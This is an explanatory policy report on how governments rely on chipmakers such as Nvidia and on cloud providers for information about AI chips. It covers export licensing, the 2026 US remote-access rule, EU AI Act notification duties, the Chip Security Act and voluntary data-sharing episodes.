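# Governments' dependence on chipmakers and cloud providers for information about AI computing power

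## Who makes, sells and runs AI chips, and what governments want to know

Artificial intelligence models run on AI chips, processors that do many simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Developers use the chips' computing power, or compute, to train models and then to answer users' requests. A few private companies design the chips, make them and run the data centers that house them. Governments restrict where the chips may go, and some have begun to regulate what developers train on them, but officials who want to know about a particular chip must mostly ask one of those companies.

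One example is a US criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a Singaporean company. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 over possible breaches of export controls. The department had spotted the suspicious activity through its own monitoring. But in May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to a joint statement that the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) issued in November.

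Governments pay attention to chips because outsiders can watch them more easily than any other part of AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contrast chips with data, algorithms and trained models, which people can easily copy and share. Chips are physical objects, large-scale AI work often needs thousands of them and a lot of electricity, and a few firms dominate several steps of their production. Sastry and colleagues also argue that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. In practice, companies do most of the measuring and reporting, and much of the disagreement in this field is about how far anyone else can verify the results.

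### The path of one chip

Nvidia designs GPUs for AI data centers but owns no chip factories, so it pays other firms to make them. It reported $107.6 billion of data-center revenue for the quarter to October 2026, more than double that of a year earlier. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* puts Nvidia's share of GPUs for AI above 80 percent, with AMD as its most direct rival. That figure excludes the custom chips that Google, Amazon and others design for their own data centers. With those included, Nvidia supplied about 65 percent of the AI computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. That graphic comes from a sponsored series, so its estimate is a rough guide at best.

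A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, then turns the design into silicon. Nvidia uses TSMC of Taiwan and, to some extent, Samsung, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). TSMC held 73 percent of the foundry market in the first quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. It is even more dominant in AI chips, and its leadership said publicly in 2024 that 99 percent of the world's AI accelerators used its technology. ASML of the Netherlands supplies TSMC and is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and the OECD reports that SK Hynix alone has more than half of that market. A government that could see these suppliers' order books could count new AI chips fairly well, at least outside China's own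 industry.

Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet then assemble and test the finished products. Server makers such as Dell and Super Micro build the chips into complete machines, and distributors and system integrators sell or install them. Nvidia's published figures are less firm for this part of the chain. In its filing for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) separates direct customers, which buy from it, from indirect customers, which buy its products through a direct customer. The direct group includes server makers, distributors, cloud companies and AI developers. Sales to this group are concentrated, and Nvidia disclosed that three unnamed direct customers accounted for 21, 17 and 16 percent of its revenue in the quarter to April. Nvidia estimates revenue from indirect customers using purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and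 other sources. It breaks down revenue by region according to where the direct customer has its headquarters, and acknowledges that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere.

Many of the servers end up with cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Governments fund some facilities, typically for academic or military use, but private companies own most AI computing power, and a few firms hold most of that private share. The largest are called hyperscalers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip acquisitions, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. In a separate breakdown, Epoch AI found that Google owned the most, mainly because of chips it designed itself, which don't appear in Nvidia's sales records.

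Smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda, are known as neoclouds. The distinction between them and the largest cloud companies depends partly on accounting categories. Between its April and July filings, Nvidia moved one company from its category for AI clouds, industry and enterprises to its hyperscale category, citing a change in that company's business model. This reclassified about $5.2 billion of the April quarter's revenue.

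The company that runs the chips may not own the building either. At a planned campus in Pike County, Ohio, the developer SB Energy will be the landlord and OpenAI will hold 20-year leases. The site will use Nvidia hardware almost exclusively, and Nvidia guarantees part of the lease and power payments.

The last group is the customers, who rent the chips to run workloads, or computing jobs such as training a model or serving its users. OpenAI and Anthropic, two very large customers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Some companies have more than one role. SpaceX, for example, trains its own models and also rents some of its capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google.

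### Four different questions

Government officials may want to know how many AI chips exist, where they are, who controls them, or what people use them for. Answering one of these questions rarely answers another.

Chip counts matter most for industrial policy and for comparisons between countries. A ministry deciding whether to subsidize domestic computing capacity wants to know how much already exists, and a security agency wants to know how much a rival has. Public counts are estimates because companies do not disclose exact sales for most chip types and periods, according to Epoch AI's methodology. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from reported revenue. Analysts usually state the result in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022, because a newer chip can do the work of two or more older ones.

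Export enforcement agencies mainly want to know where chips are, so that they can stop diversion, the movement of a controlled chip to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the controls, and the Justice Department prosecutes criminal cases. Energy ministries and grid operators also ask where chips are, but they do so to plan the power supply. They need to know how many megawatts a site will draw and when, while export investigators need the chips' serial numbers, so records collected for one purpose are of little use for the other.

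Control is harder to determine, since the owner of a chip, the company that rents it and that company's parent can be in three different countries. Export officials care because US rules depend partly on who owns or controls a buyer. Competition authorities care because a company that controls computing power can come to control a market, and agencies in France, Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have studied the largest providers' shares of their cloud markets. Governments that subsidize domestic capacity want to know whether a foreign-owned data center on their soil would still serve them if its owner, or the owner's government, decided it should stop.

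AI regulators most need to know how chips are used, and this is what they can learn least about from counting chips. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. To apply that rule, a regulator needs a figure for one computing job, which may have run on rented chips in several places. Sastry and colleagues explore several options, including an international registry of AI chips, compulsory reports on training runs from cloud providers and developers, and ways of monitoring workloads that protect customers' privacy. The registry would help regulators find out who owns chips and where they are, but not what the chips have computed.

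Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was using between about 1.0 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about how Google divides its chips among the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other AI products. A government with a perfect register of the chips Google owns would face the same uncertainty.

### Licenses and declarations

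An export license is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient, usually for a stated use. Whether a sale of AI chips needs one depends on the chip, the destination and the buyer. US rules grade a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Other factors include the speed of its memory and of its links to other chips. According to Nvidia, its more powerful products need a license for export to China and other listed countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. They also need one if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the shipment is going.

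Many sales never lead to a license application. In January 2025 the US government published a rule that would have required licenses worldwide, but in May it said it would rescind the rule. Singapore is not on any of the lists of restricted destinations, so whether a sale to a company there needs a license depends largely on who owns the company. The seller has to judge first whether the sale needs one.

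When a license is required, the seller applies to BIS and states the item, quantity, value, buyer, recipient, final user and intended use. For most commercial shipments leaving the United States, the exporter or its agent also files an electronic declaration of the goods' classification, value, recipient and destination country. Officials can question any of this information, refuse the license or attach conditions to it, and prosecute false statements. They can also make an end-use check, a visit to confirm that the goods are in the place and with the party the exporter named. But officials start with what companies tell them and later verify only some of it.

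The declarations also miss many shipments, because they cover only goods leaving the United States and Nvidia's supply chain is mainly in Asia. A server shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia can fall under US export law because American technology went into its chips, but the shipment produces no US export declaration. The licenses that allow Nvidia to sell small numbers of H200 chips to certain Chinese customers are an exception, because they require the chips to be inspected in the United States first.

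Sellers do not always know firsthand who ends up using their chips. When the Commerce Department asked Nvidia to look into how its products had reached China, Nvidia asked large distributors such as Super Micro and Dell to spot-check their customers in Southeast Asia, according to Reuters' *US asks Nvidia to investigate how its chips ended up in China*, relaying a report by The Information. If the report is right, any findings from those checks that reached the department had passed through at least two companies with an interest in the answer.

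### Why governments know less

Economists speak of information asymmetry when one party knows relevant facts that the other does not know and cannot easily find out. The textbook example is a used car, whose owner knows its faults while the buyer has to guess. Regulators are in the buyer's position with most industries, and clearly so with AI chips. But the term can mislead, because a government may be ignorant about chips for reasons that have little to do with a company knowing more.

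Sometimes nobody has the data. Nvidia estimates its own revenue from indirect customers, so an official who demanded that figure would receive an estimate. In other cases a company holds the records but the government has no legal power to demand them, most obviously when they belong to a distributor or cloud provider abroad. An agency may also have the power, or even the records, but too few people with the time and training to use them. A reporting law would help where legal power is missing, but it would not supply facts that no one recorded, and it might only add to the backlog at an agency short of analysts.

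Outsiders cannot always tell which of these problems is responsible. The two US departments did not explain why a request for Nvidia's records came in May 2025 in an investigation that began in 2024. A lack of legal authority is an unlikely explanation, because BIS can already require exporters to produce records of controlled transactions. The explanation might be a shortage of staff or the ordinary sequence of an investigation.

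Proposals for getting governments more information about AI computing power fall into three broad groups. Some people want the law to require chipmakers and cloud providers to report their sales, their customers and the largest computing jobs, because they think companies have little reason to volunteer information that might lose them business. Others would rely on voluntary sharing and on checks that the companies run themselves, arguing that the companies understand the technology best and that mandates put trade secrets and sales at risk. A third group wants governments to gather the information themselves, through inspections, intelligence, satellite images or technical tests of the chips, so that officials can check companies' claims against independent evidence.

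## The case for requiring companies to report

If a cloud company asks new customers who owns them and what they plan to train, and passes the answers on to a government, those customers can switch to a competitor that doesn't ask. No company wants to go first, but all of them might accept a legal duty to report that also applied to their competitors. Such a duty would also make it a violation to leave required information out of a report, whereas omissions from a voluntary disclosure usually break no rule.

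### Cloud providers as regulatory intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed version of this view for AI. Most advanced AI development happens inside private companies, and Heim and colleagues think developers' reports about themselves may not be reliable, because the incentives to obscure results are growing. But when a developer rents its chips, a second company also has a record of how much it used. This company is the compute provider, their term for any firm that supplies computing power for AI, and it has to know roughly how much hardware its customers used to bill them. A regulator could compare that record with what the developer reported.

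Political scientists call a body in this position a regulatory intermediary. Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal set out the standard model in 2017, in which an intermediary stands between a regulator and the target whose conduct the regulator wants to control. The regulator uses the intermediary for something it lacks, such as access, expertise or staff, and so comes to depend on a body with interests of its own.

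Similar arrangements are common in other industries. Airlines keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding when the rules require it. Banks verify their customers, keep transaction records and try to stop money laundering. Some governments make telecoms companies store customer activity data for a fixed period. Cloud companies already have to report child sexual abuse material they detect. Heim and colleagues would extend such duties to large AI workloads and give compute providers four roles.

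Providers acting as securers would protect models, training data and data centers from theft and attack. This role has the least to do with informing governments, though a government worried about stolen models has an interest in it.

As record keepers, cloud providers would store selected, high-level information about how customers use their infrastructure, mainly who used how much computing power. Officials could use these records to follow national trends or, after an incident, to trace a model back to a real person or company. Heim and colleagues treat reporting as separate from record keeping. A provider could keep detailed records for years and hand over only the items a law specified.

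Besides storing what customers tell them, verifiers would check customers' identities and whether developers had reported training runs that crossed a legal threshold. Heim and colleagues argue that billing and basic technical data would probably let a provider recognize a large training run and estimate its size, but not see what data went into it.

As enforcers, cloud companies would cut off or limit a customer's access, for example when a developer lacked a legally required license. Heim and colleagues propose this role only for some cases. It is the most intrusive of the four roles because a cloud company would be acting against its own customer on the state's behalf.

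Requiring providers to report works best when the provider and the developer are separate companies with different interests, but often they are not. Google trains its models on its own chips, and Microsoft and Amazon have close ties to developers that rent from them. Heim and colleagues answer that the duties must also cover internal use, so that a company cannot avoid them by claiming it is not a customer. That closes the legal gap, but a regulator checking Google's account of a training run would still have only Google's records to use. Epoch AI estimates that Google is the largest single owner of AI computing power, so this seriously limits the argument that providers' reports give regulators a second source for checking developers' claims.

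### Executive Order 14110

The United States had begun to build part of this system by the time Heim and colleagues wrote. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which based its main reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act. This 1950 law gives the president powers over industry for national defense, including the power to demand information from companies, so Biden needed no new legislation. Critics objected that Congress had written the act to secure military supplies, not for the routine supervision of software developers.

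The order required the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of reports. Companies developing the most powerful models had to describe their training plans, how they protected the trained models from theft, who possessed them, and what safety tests had found. Companies that acquired or held a very large computing cluster had to disclose its location and computing power.

Until the department wrote better definitions, a model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if it learned mainly from biological sequence data. A cluster counted if its machines sat in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at about 10^15 operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, so a cluster needed roughly 100,000 H100s to reach the threshold. No publicly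 known data center was that large when Biden signed the order.

Two proposed rules would have turned these duties into a permanent system. In January 2024 the department proposed that American cloud companies run a customer identification program for their foreign customers, much as banks do. The companies would have had to verify each customer's identity and who ultimately owned the account, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The proposal relied on emergency economic powers and took up an order President Trump signed in January 2021.

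In September 2024 BIS proposed the second rule, which covered American developers and cluster owners. Each quarter, a company would have told BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds that it had under way or planned for the next six months, and then answered the bureau's questions. BIS raised the networking speed in the cluster definition to 300 gigabits per second and kept the 10^26 figure for models. It expected no more than about 15 companies to have anything to report.

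Under the two proposals, cloud companies would have reported only on foreign customers. If an American developer rented chips from an American provider, officials would have heard about the training run only from the developer. To close that gap, Heim and colleagues wanted providers to also record and validate computing use by domestic customers above the threshold.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and neither proposal became a final rule. The government had used the Defense Production Act to collect some reports in 2024, but it did not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were accurate or whether officials learned anything from them. But the episode shows how easily a reporting duty can disappear when it rests on a president's order rather than a law passed by Congress.

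### The European notification duty

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a company that offers a general-purpose model to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will, whichever comes first. Developers reserve computing power long before a large training run begins, so they can often tell in advance that a model will cross the threshold. They may argue in the notification that their model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission decides.

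A company has to calculate whether it has crossed the threshold, and guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 describe two methods. The first is to multiply the number of chips by the length of the run, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak actually achieved. For example, 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak perform about 4 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. The second is to multiply six by the number of the model's parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, and by the number of text fragments it trained on. A regulator who had both sets of inputs could check one result against the other.

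However, the developer holds both sets of inputs, and the duty does not cover the cloud company that rented out the chips. In Heim and colleagues' terms, the European law has a regulator and a target but no intermediary. The Commission can request documents and has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026, so a developer that ignores the duty takes a risk. But the Commission has no second source from which it would routinely learn of an unreported run.

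### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS's reporting requirements grew out of its export controls. For years the bureau held that renting out computing power did not count as an export, including in advisory opinions in 2009 and 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could therefore rent time on one in Malaysia. BIS had already made some license applicants disclose such arrangements before January 2026, when it published a rule in the Federal Register requiring applicants to list remote users located or headquartered in China, Russia and six other places. The rule also required the company receiving the chips to run know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access.

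The bureau went much further on November 16, 2026, when it released an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The rule, set out in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), came into force three days later. It requires a license to send advanced AI chips to any data center outside the United States that will give "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The bureau will judge applications case by case.

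The duty continues after the sale. If a data center takes delivery and later starts serving such customers on that scale, its owner or operator needs a license then. Operators that were already doing so before publication have 90 days from November 19, until mid-February 2027, to get one, or they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, adds that the control still applies to a chip after someone builds it into a foreign-made machine, and binds whoever holds it, even if they took no part in the original sale. The firm also thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier deployments are open to challenge.

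Whether a seller needs a license depends on whether it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to such a use. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, which officials may infer when a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. BIS also tells data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including indirect ownership. Nvidia soon passed the message on, warning customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, as Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. A chipmaker that relays the government's demands to its customers is already acting as a regulatory intermediary.

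One exemption depends on the workload. Commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, need no license. But a chip that ranks videos can also train a language model, so an operator relying on the exemption must either have a way to tell which its customer is doing or take the customer's word for it. The rule therefore gives operators something close to the verifier role.

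The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them, because BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion there. Until November, a seller could often ship to an independent company in Singapore without applying for anything. Now officials should hear about such a sale before the chips leave, whereas in the Megaspeed investigation they asked Nvidia for sales records after the deliveries.

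Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if reports are filed. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the American companies file these reports themselves each month. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, says the duty falls on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips. The firm's reading deserves more weight because it follows the rule's own categories of exporter, reexporter and transferor. The difference matters because a seller can report where it delivered a chip but may not know where the buyer moved it six months later.

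The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Commerce Department used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual advance comment period, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS may still revise the rule.

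### How much is 12 million TPP?

"Significant" computing power means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP) across all the chips the customers have access to. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The threshold is therefore roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers of eight chips each.

That is a small number for the industry, and it is smaller still with newer hardware. Nvidia sells its Blackwell chips in racks of 72, each with a TPP of about 2.9 million, so five racks are enough to exceed the threshold.

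| Threshold | What it measures | In H100 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, clusters (revoked) | 10^20 operations per second | About 100,000 chips |
| January 2025 worldwide rule, small-order exemption (never enforced) | 26,900,000 TPP per buyer per year | About 1,700 chips |
| November 2026 rule | More than 12,000,000 TPP of remote access | About 760 chips |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP in training | 760 chips for about a year |

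The exemption in the second row comes from a summary of the January 2025 rule by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The last row assumes that the chips run at 40 percent of their peak. A customer with access to just under 12,000,000 TPP could not train a leading model in any reasonable time, but it could still run experiments, adapt existing models or serve many users. BIS has evidently chosen to cover mid-sized customers as well as the largest ones.

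An operator can usually count the chips it has assigned to each customer, but it is much harder to identify anyone else who could know that a customer's total had passed 760. Nvidia may know how many chips the site received, but its sales records do not show who rents them, and operators choose whether to install its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. The exporter knows what the operator said about its customers on the day of the sale, but a year later the operator can reassign a few dozen servers from a Thai bank to a Chinese developer without shipping anything. The electricity company cannot easily tell either, because 760 H100s in their servers draw about one megawatt, too little to stand out in the load of a large data center.

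Each customer knows only how much computing power it rents itself. If the threshold applies to the combined use of all Chinese-headquartered customers at a site, as Morrison Foerster's description suggests, none of them can tell when the total passes it. The operator can also get the total wrong, because the rule covers indirect access. A reseller in Singapore may be renting on behalf of a company in Shanghai, and the operator will undercount if it doesn't know that.

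BIS tried to stop operators from evading the threshold by spreading a customer over several buildings. It counts a customer's access jointly across "linked" data centers, meaning sites that are networked to work as one. But three unrelated operators could still rent 700 chips each to the same customer, and none would have to apply because each would be under the threshold. Those chips could hardly train one large model together, because training needs very fast connections between them, but they could do plenty of other work.

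A license requirement gives officials incomplete information. BIS learns about operators that apply and about American buyers covered by the reports. It learns nothing about an operator that honestly counts 740 chips, which is below the licensing threshold, or about one that counts 900, which is above it, and doesn't apply. Supporters of mandates could reasonably ask for a separate reporting duty that starts well below the threshold, so that officials could see who was approaching it.

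### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in both chambers in May 2025, which would require exporters to equip their chips with a way to check whether they have been diverted. The original bill specified location verification, a technical test of where a chip is. It also required license holders to promptly report to BIS any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or the wrong hands, or had been tampered with.

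The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version in March 2026. The bill, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which can be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and the options include periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that audits at regular intervals let smugglers prepare, and argues that inspections should come at random or at very short notice. The objection is sound, although the quoted wording does not stop the department from ordering surprise visits.

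The chip industry has opposed the bill, partly over whether the technology is ready. Newsroom America, relaying a November report in MIT Technology Review, says Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's backers, that the tracking was technically feasible. If this secondhand account is accurate, the industry's public opposition obscured what Nvidia had told a lawmaker in private, which is an argument against leaving disclosure to the companies.

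The bill's best chance is inclusion in the defense authorization act, which Congress passes every year. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures to the act. The Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act were all under discussion at the time. Rehman wrote in mid-November that negotiations over including the Chip Security Act were continuing. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott's was the last approval three such bills needed, and Faisal expected the text within days.

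The Chip Security Act is probably one of the three, but as of December 5 it was not law and its wording could still change. The most prominent measure alongside it in the Senate is Jim Banks's AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The two bills largely complement each other, because a sales ban gives smugglers a stronger motive and officials then have more need to know where chips end up.

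### Cost, confidentiality and the store of secrets

Opponents of mandates point first to the economic cost, and the November rule has already raised such concerns in Southeast Asia. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021, and analysts warn that closer scrutiny could slow the sector, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects tighter US rules to dampen demand for AI computing in the region, according to Park's *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (2026). In Thailand, the concern is that the exemption will give American cloud companies an advantage over their competitors, according to The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026).

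Most of that burden comes from licensing, with its delays and possible refusals. The Thai complaint has force because reporting alone is a lighter burden, and American companies report while their competitors wait for permission. Malaysia's response suggests that the United States is not the only government that wants this information. Malaysia's government told data centers to comply with the US rules, and Park reports that it is considering its own law to oversee data centers and their use of advanced chips.

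Supporters of reporting answer the cost objection mainly with thresholds. Heim and colleagues expect little harm to competition because their scheme would cover only providers that can support large-scale AI and customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The 2024 proposal for about 15 companies fits that description. The November rule fits it less well, because 760 H100s rent for about $13 million a year at an illustrative price of two dollars per chip-hour. Smaller cloud companies will therefore have to investigate customers too, and a compliance department is a heavier expense for them than for Amazon.

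A low threshold can also overwhelm the regulator. American financial firms face penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions but hardly any for reporting too many. They file more than four million such reports a year, and investigators read only some of them closely. A reporting requirement for computing power would need to produce few enough filings for BIS to act on them.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. A developer's use of computing power can reveal when its next model is coming and how large it will be. A chipmaker's filings would reveal its customers and make its prices easy to work out. Cloud companies fear that foreign customers will move to providers whose governments ask for less, and Heim and colleagues concede that oversight could affect American providers' sales abroad, particularly to foreign public bodies. They think many countries would ultimately need to adopt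 the scheme to keep AI work from moving to the country with the loosest rules.

The law already offers companies some protection. Information that the government obtains under the Defense Production Act stays confidential if the company asks, unless the president finds that secrecy would harm the national defense. An official who willfully discloses confidential information can go to prison. The Export Control Reform Act shields license applications from public-records requests. For comments on the November rule, BIS asks companies to submit one version with the sensitive parts marked and another for the public. In Europe, the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets in the documents they receive.

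Such laws restrain officials, competitors and journalists, but not foreign intelligence services. A single database of where the largest clusters are, who owns them and who is training what would be among the more attractive targets in any government. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into the email of the US Commerce Secretary, whose department would have held the reports under Executive Order 14110.

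Designers of reporting schemes can respond by collecting less. Companies could report totals by country, quarter and chip type, which would be enough for industrial policy and would expose no individual customer. But an investigator cannot use a national total to find a missing server. Heim and colleagues separate keeping records from reporting them, which is more promising for that purpose. Providers would keep the detailed records themselves, in a form set by law. Officials would receive a short notice when a customer crossed a threshold, and could demand the rest when they had grounds to. This would avoid creating a central store that could be stolen, but officials would have to rely on each provider to have kept complete records for years before anyone asked to see them.

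## The case for voluntary sharing and company-run checks

A company can't report where its AI chips are until someone develops a way to locate them, which is mostly engineering work. Supporters of voluntary arrangements want chipmakers to do this work and share the results by agreement. Nvidia designs the firmware, the low-level software built into its chips, and controls the digital certificates used to verify a chip's identity. An agency would need Nvidia's help to build its own identity test.

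US officials have sometimes taken a similar view. During the worldwide chip shortage, the US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) called the private sector "best positioned to address the near-term challenge". The remark was about producing chips rather than disclosing data, but the department had also relied on companies for its information, which it gathered by asking them.

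Nvidia adds that some mandates would make its products less safe. In August 2025, some politicians and commentators were proposing that exported chips carry a kill switch to disable them remotely. The company replied that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), and warned that such features would give hackers a way in. That is a reasonable objection to kill switches, but it does not apply to the reporting that Heim and colleagues propose, because a duty to report sales or customers does not require changing the chip.

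A stronger argument is that companies can act faster than governments. The Chip Security Act has been before Congress since May 2025. By that December, Nvidia was privately demonstrating location software. It released the software generally in May 2026 and announced on November 30 that a large group of foreign customers would have to use it. Nvidia also acted slightly before BIS on renting chips to Chinese companies. By November 7, nine days before BIS released its rule, Nvidia had reportedly set foreign cloud providers a threshold of 51 percent non-Chinese revenue (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Nvidia may have known the rule was coming, in which case BIS deserves some of the credit.

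Supporters also expect companies to tell a business partner more than they would tell an enforcement agency. Suppose a data-center operator in Malaysia finds that 20 servers are missing. It can ask its supplier for help tracing them. Telling BIS could start a criminal case in which the operator is a suspect, so its lawyers will first want to settle exactly what it has to disclose. BIS recognizes this problem and counts voluntary self-disclosure in a company's favor when it sets penalties. However, the supplier may never pass on what it hears to the government, which weakens the supporters' argument.

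Finally, chipmakers can use contracts to get information from foreign operators over whom American officials have little power. A chipmaker can refuse to supply an operator that won't answer questions, which is a serious threat while chips are scarce. Nvidia's customers may therefore have little choice about taking part in a scheme, even if Nvidia itself joins voluntarily.

### The 2021 request for chip-shortage data

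By September 2021, a chip shortage had idled American car factories, and Commerce Department officials had spent months trying to find out how companies allocated their supply. Many companies refused to hand over business data, according to the Taipei Times (2021). That month the department gave companies 45 days to answer a questionnaire. It covered their key customers, production capacity and inventories, according to Windows Central's *Chipmakers share data with U.S. government to combat global chip shortage* (2021). Answering was voluntary, but Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned that she might use the Defense Production Act. "I don't want to have to do anything compulsory," she told the industry, but companies that did not comply would "leave me no choice".

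Some companies were willing from the start. A department spokesperson named Intel, General Motors, Infineon and SK Hynix among those that planned to be "very forthcoming", according to Just Auto. TSMC pushed back. The request put South Korean chipmakers in a difficult position because the industry widely regards sales, inventory and client data as corporate secrets, KED Global reported. Raimondo spent the last two weeks before the November 8 deadline calling the chief executives of the major producers. All of them had promised to comply by the deadline, according to Bloomberg's *All Major Chipmakers Pledge to Give U.S. Requested Data*.

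The producers had promised somewhat less than the department first asked for. They would not hand over sensitive customer data, according to WhichCar, which cited Automotive News. They could describe the type of company they sold to instead of naming it, according to an NPR report carried by KWBU. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, asked officials to treat the data with "sensitivity and anonymity".

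More than 150 companies answered, including nearly every major chip producer, and the department rated the quantity and quality of the information as high. But Raimondo told reporters that "in a few instances" the department "didn't really get what we needed" and that officials would go back to those companies one by one. Shepardson (2022) reports in *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices* that she declined to say which companies had complied.

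Officials learned a good deal. Buyers' median inventory of the chips they found hardest to get had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. Median demand for the chips they highlighted had risen by as much as 17 percent. The main bottleneck was a lack of capacity at chip factories. The department could also identify the scarcest types, such as the older microcontrollers used in cars and medical devices. The medians cover only the products that respondents singled out, so they are weak evidence about the wider chip market.

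Raimondo also said that the answers showed no evidence of hoarding. This finding is much weaker, because a company that was hoarding chips was unlikely to volunteer that, and without customers' names officials could not easily compare a producer's shipments with a buyer's reported stock.

Nearly everyone who answered the request wanted the shortage to end, an advantage that most questions about AI chips lack. Producers had another reason to report a lack of factory capacity, because the administration was asking Congress for $52 billion to subsidize production in the United States. A company has no comparable reason to be forthcoming when officials ask about smuggling among its customers.

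### Spot checks in Southeast Asia

In 2024, the Commerce Department asked how Nvidia's products had reached China. Nvidia then asked the server makers Super Micro and Dell to verify that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025), which cited a December 2024 report by The Information.

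A server maker is in some ways well placed to inspect the servers it sells. It has the serial numbers and the delivery address, its engineers know the hardware, and a customer that wants repairs and further deliveries has a reason to let them in. BIS, by contrast, would have to send an officer abroad, often with the host government's agreement.

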